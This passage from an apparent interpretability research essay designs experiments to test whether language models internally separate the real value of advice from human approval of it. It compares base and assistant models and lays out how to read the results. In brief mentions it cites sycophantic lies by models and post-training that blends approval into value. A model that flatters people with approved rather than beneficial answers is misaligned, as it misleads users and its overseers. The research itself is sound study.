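The last three models are as important as the first, because only models like these could show that a method finds two directions in every model, even those that learned only one rule. Such a method would be useless. The researcher should also test the models' predictions on blue food that grew above ground, to confirm that they learned the intended rules. Raising the correlation from 0.90 to 0.99 would show how much overlap makes the method fail.

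Success here would show that the method can separate two closely correlated quantities, but not that a direction in an ordinary model represents goodness, since "healthy for the Tarn" is a simple fact about an invented people. Rules learned in a short round of training may also be easier to find than whatever a model absorbed from trillions of words.

### Comparing base and assistant models

The last step is to repeat the tests on a base model and on the assistant trained from it. If the base model already separates value from approval, human ratings can't be the source of the distinction. If only the assistant does, post-training probably created it. Training on ratings could also blend two estimates that used to be distinct, or leave both in place but make the model's choices depend more on approval. Truth probes detected sycophantic lies less well after post-training, which hints at such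 a change for truth.

Base models don't reliably answer questions, so the examples would have to be written as stories. A narrator could describe the man, the advice and the person who judges it, and the researcher could compare the probabilities of different continuations. The assistant should read the same stories, because otherwise any difference between the models might come from the change of format. The steering experiments in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* used only models trained to follow instructions, so they don't show whether base models make the same distinctions.

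Researchers should also fit a new probe to the second model rather than only reusing the first model's probe. Training a Qwen model to be a sadist gave it new preference directions that the old probe missed. If a base model's value probe fails on the assistant, a similar change might be the reason, and a newly fitted probe could find the estimate again. Where developers publish versions from the middle of post-training, researchers could also see whether any change came from imitating good answers or from reinforcement learning.

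### How to read the results

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| A probe predicts value on crossed examples, and neither steering nor the changed-rater test has been tried | The decoding claim |
| One direction follows consequences and ignores raters, and another does the reverse | The independence claim |
| The best value probe follows both consequences and raters | A blend of value and approval, or a probe fitted to poorly crossed examples |
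| The value direction ignores individual raters but follows public taste | A representation of population approval |
| Each direction changes its own forecast, and both affect the model's choices in different ways | The use claim |
| Each direction changes its own forecast, but only approval affects choices | Separate estimates, with little use of value in choosing |
| The changed-rater test works, but steering has no effect | The independence claim, with the use claim still open |
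| The method finds two directions in a model trained on only one planted rule | Nothing about ordinary models until someone repairs the method |
| The base model separates the two, and the assistant doesn't | Post-training blended them |

A direction that tracks neither raters nor consequences probably represents something descriptive, such as topic or tone. Failing to find a value direction would be weaker evidence than finding one, because the model might represent value nonlinearly, or have separate directions for health, money and pride without combining them.

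### Disagreement with idealised approval

None of these experiments can separate value from idealised approval. On a response-dependent account of welfare, they are the same thing. Even if that account is wrong, the labels for the two would be the same, because a person's own later report is about the best available evidence for both. The correlation between the labels, r(v,a), would then be 1, which makes the denominator of the partial correlation zero and the result undefined.

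Suppose a value direction passes every test but gives a low score to advice that people still endorse after learning the facts and thinking them over, such as encouragement that led a man to leave a well-paid job for a poorly paid one he loves. The low score may reflect a real flaw in the advice that people missed. It is at least as likely that the direction is slightly inaccurate, or that the model puts too much weight on money because so much of its training text does.

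Work on truth gives some reason to suspect that disagreements between a probe and a model's answers come from error. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) studied such disagreements in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In most cases the probe or the model was unsure, though some researchers had taken them as signs that a model knows the truth and states something else. The probe and the model also had different strengths. On science questions GPT-J was right 84.1% of the time and the probe 88.6%, but a weighted average of their predictions was right 90.5% of the time. Liu and colleagues could establish all this because science questions have known answers.

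For value, a researcher could run a similar test using opinions that later change. The researcher would take 100 cases in which the value direction disagrees with people's first reaction, give those people the relevant facts, and wait. If people's opinions change to match the direction in 80 of the cases, the direction is tracking something closer to their considered judgment than their first reaction was. But this test can show only that the direction predicts idealised approval. In the cases where people never change their minds, a philosopher who thinks value is independent of approval could still hold that the direction is right and the people are wrong, and no further measurement of the model or the people would settle the question.
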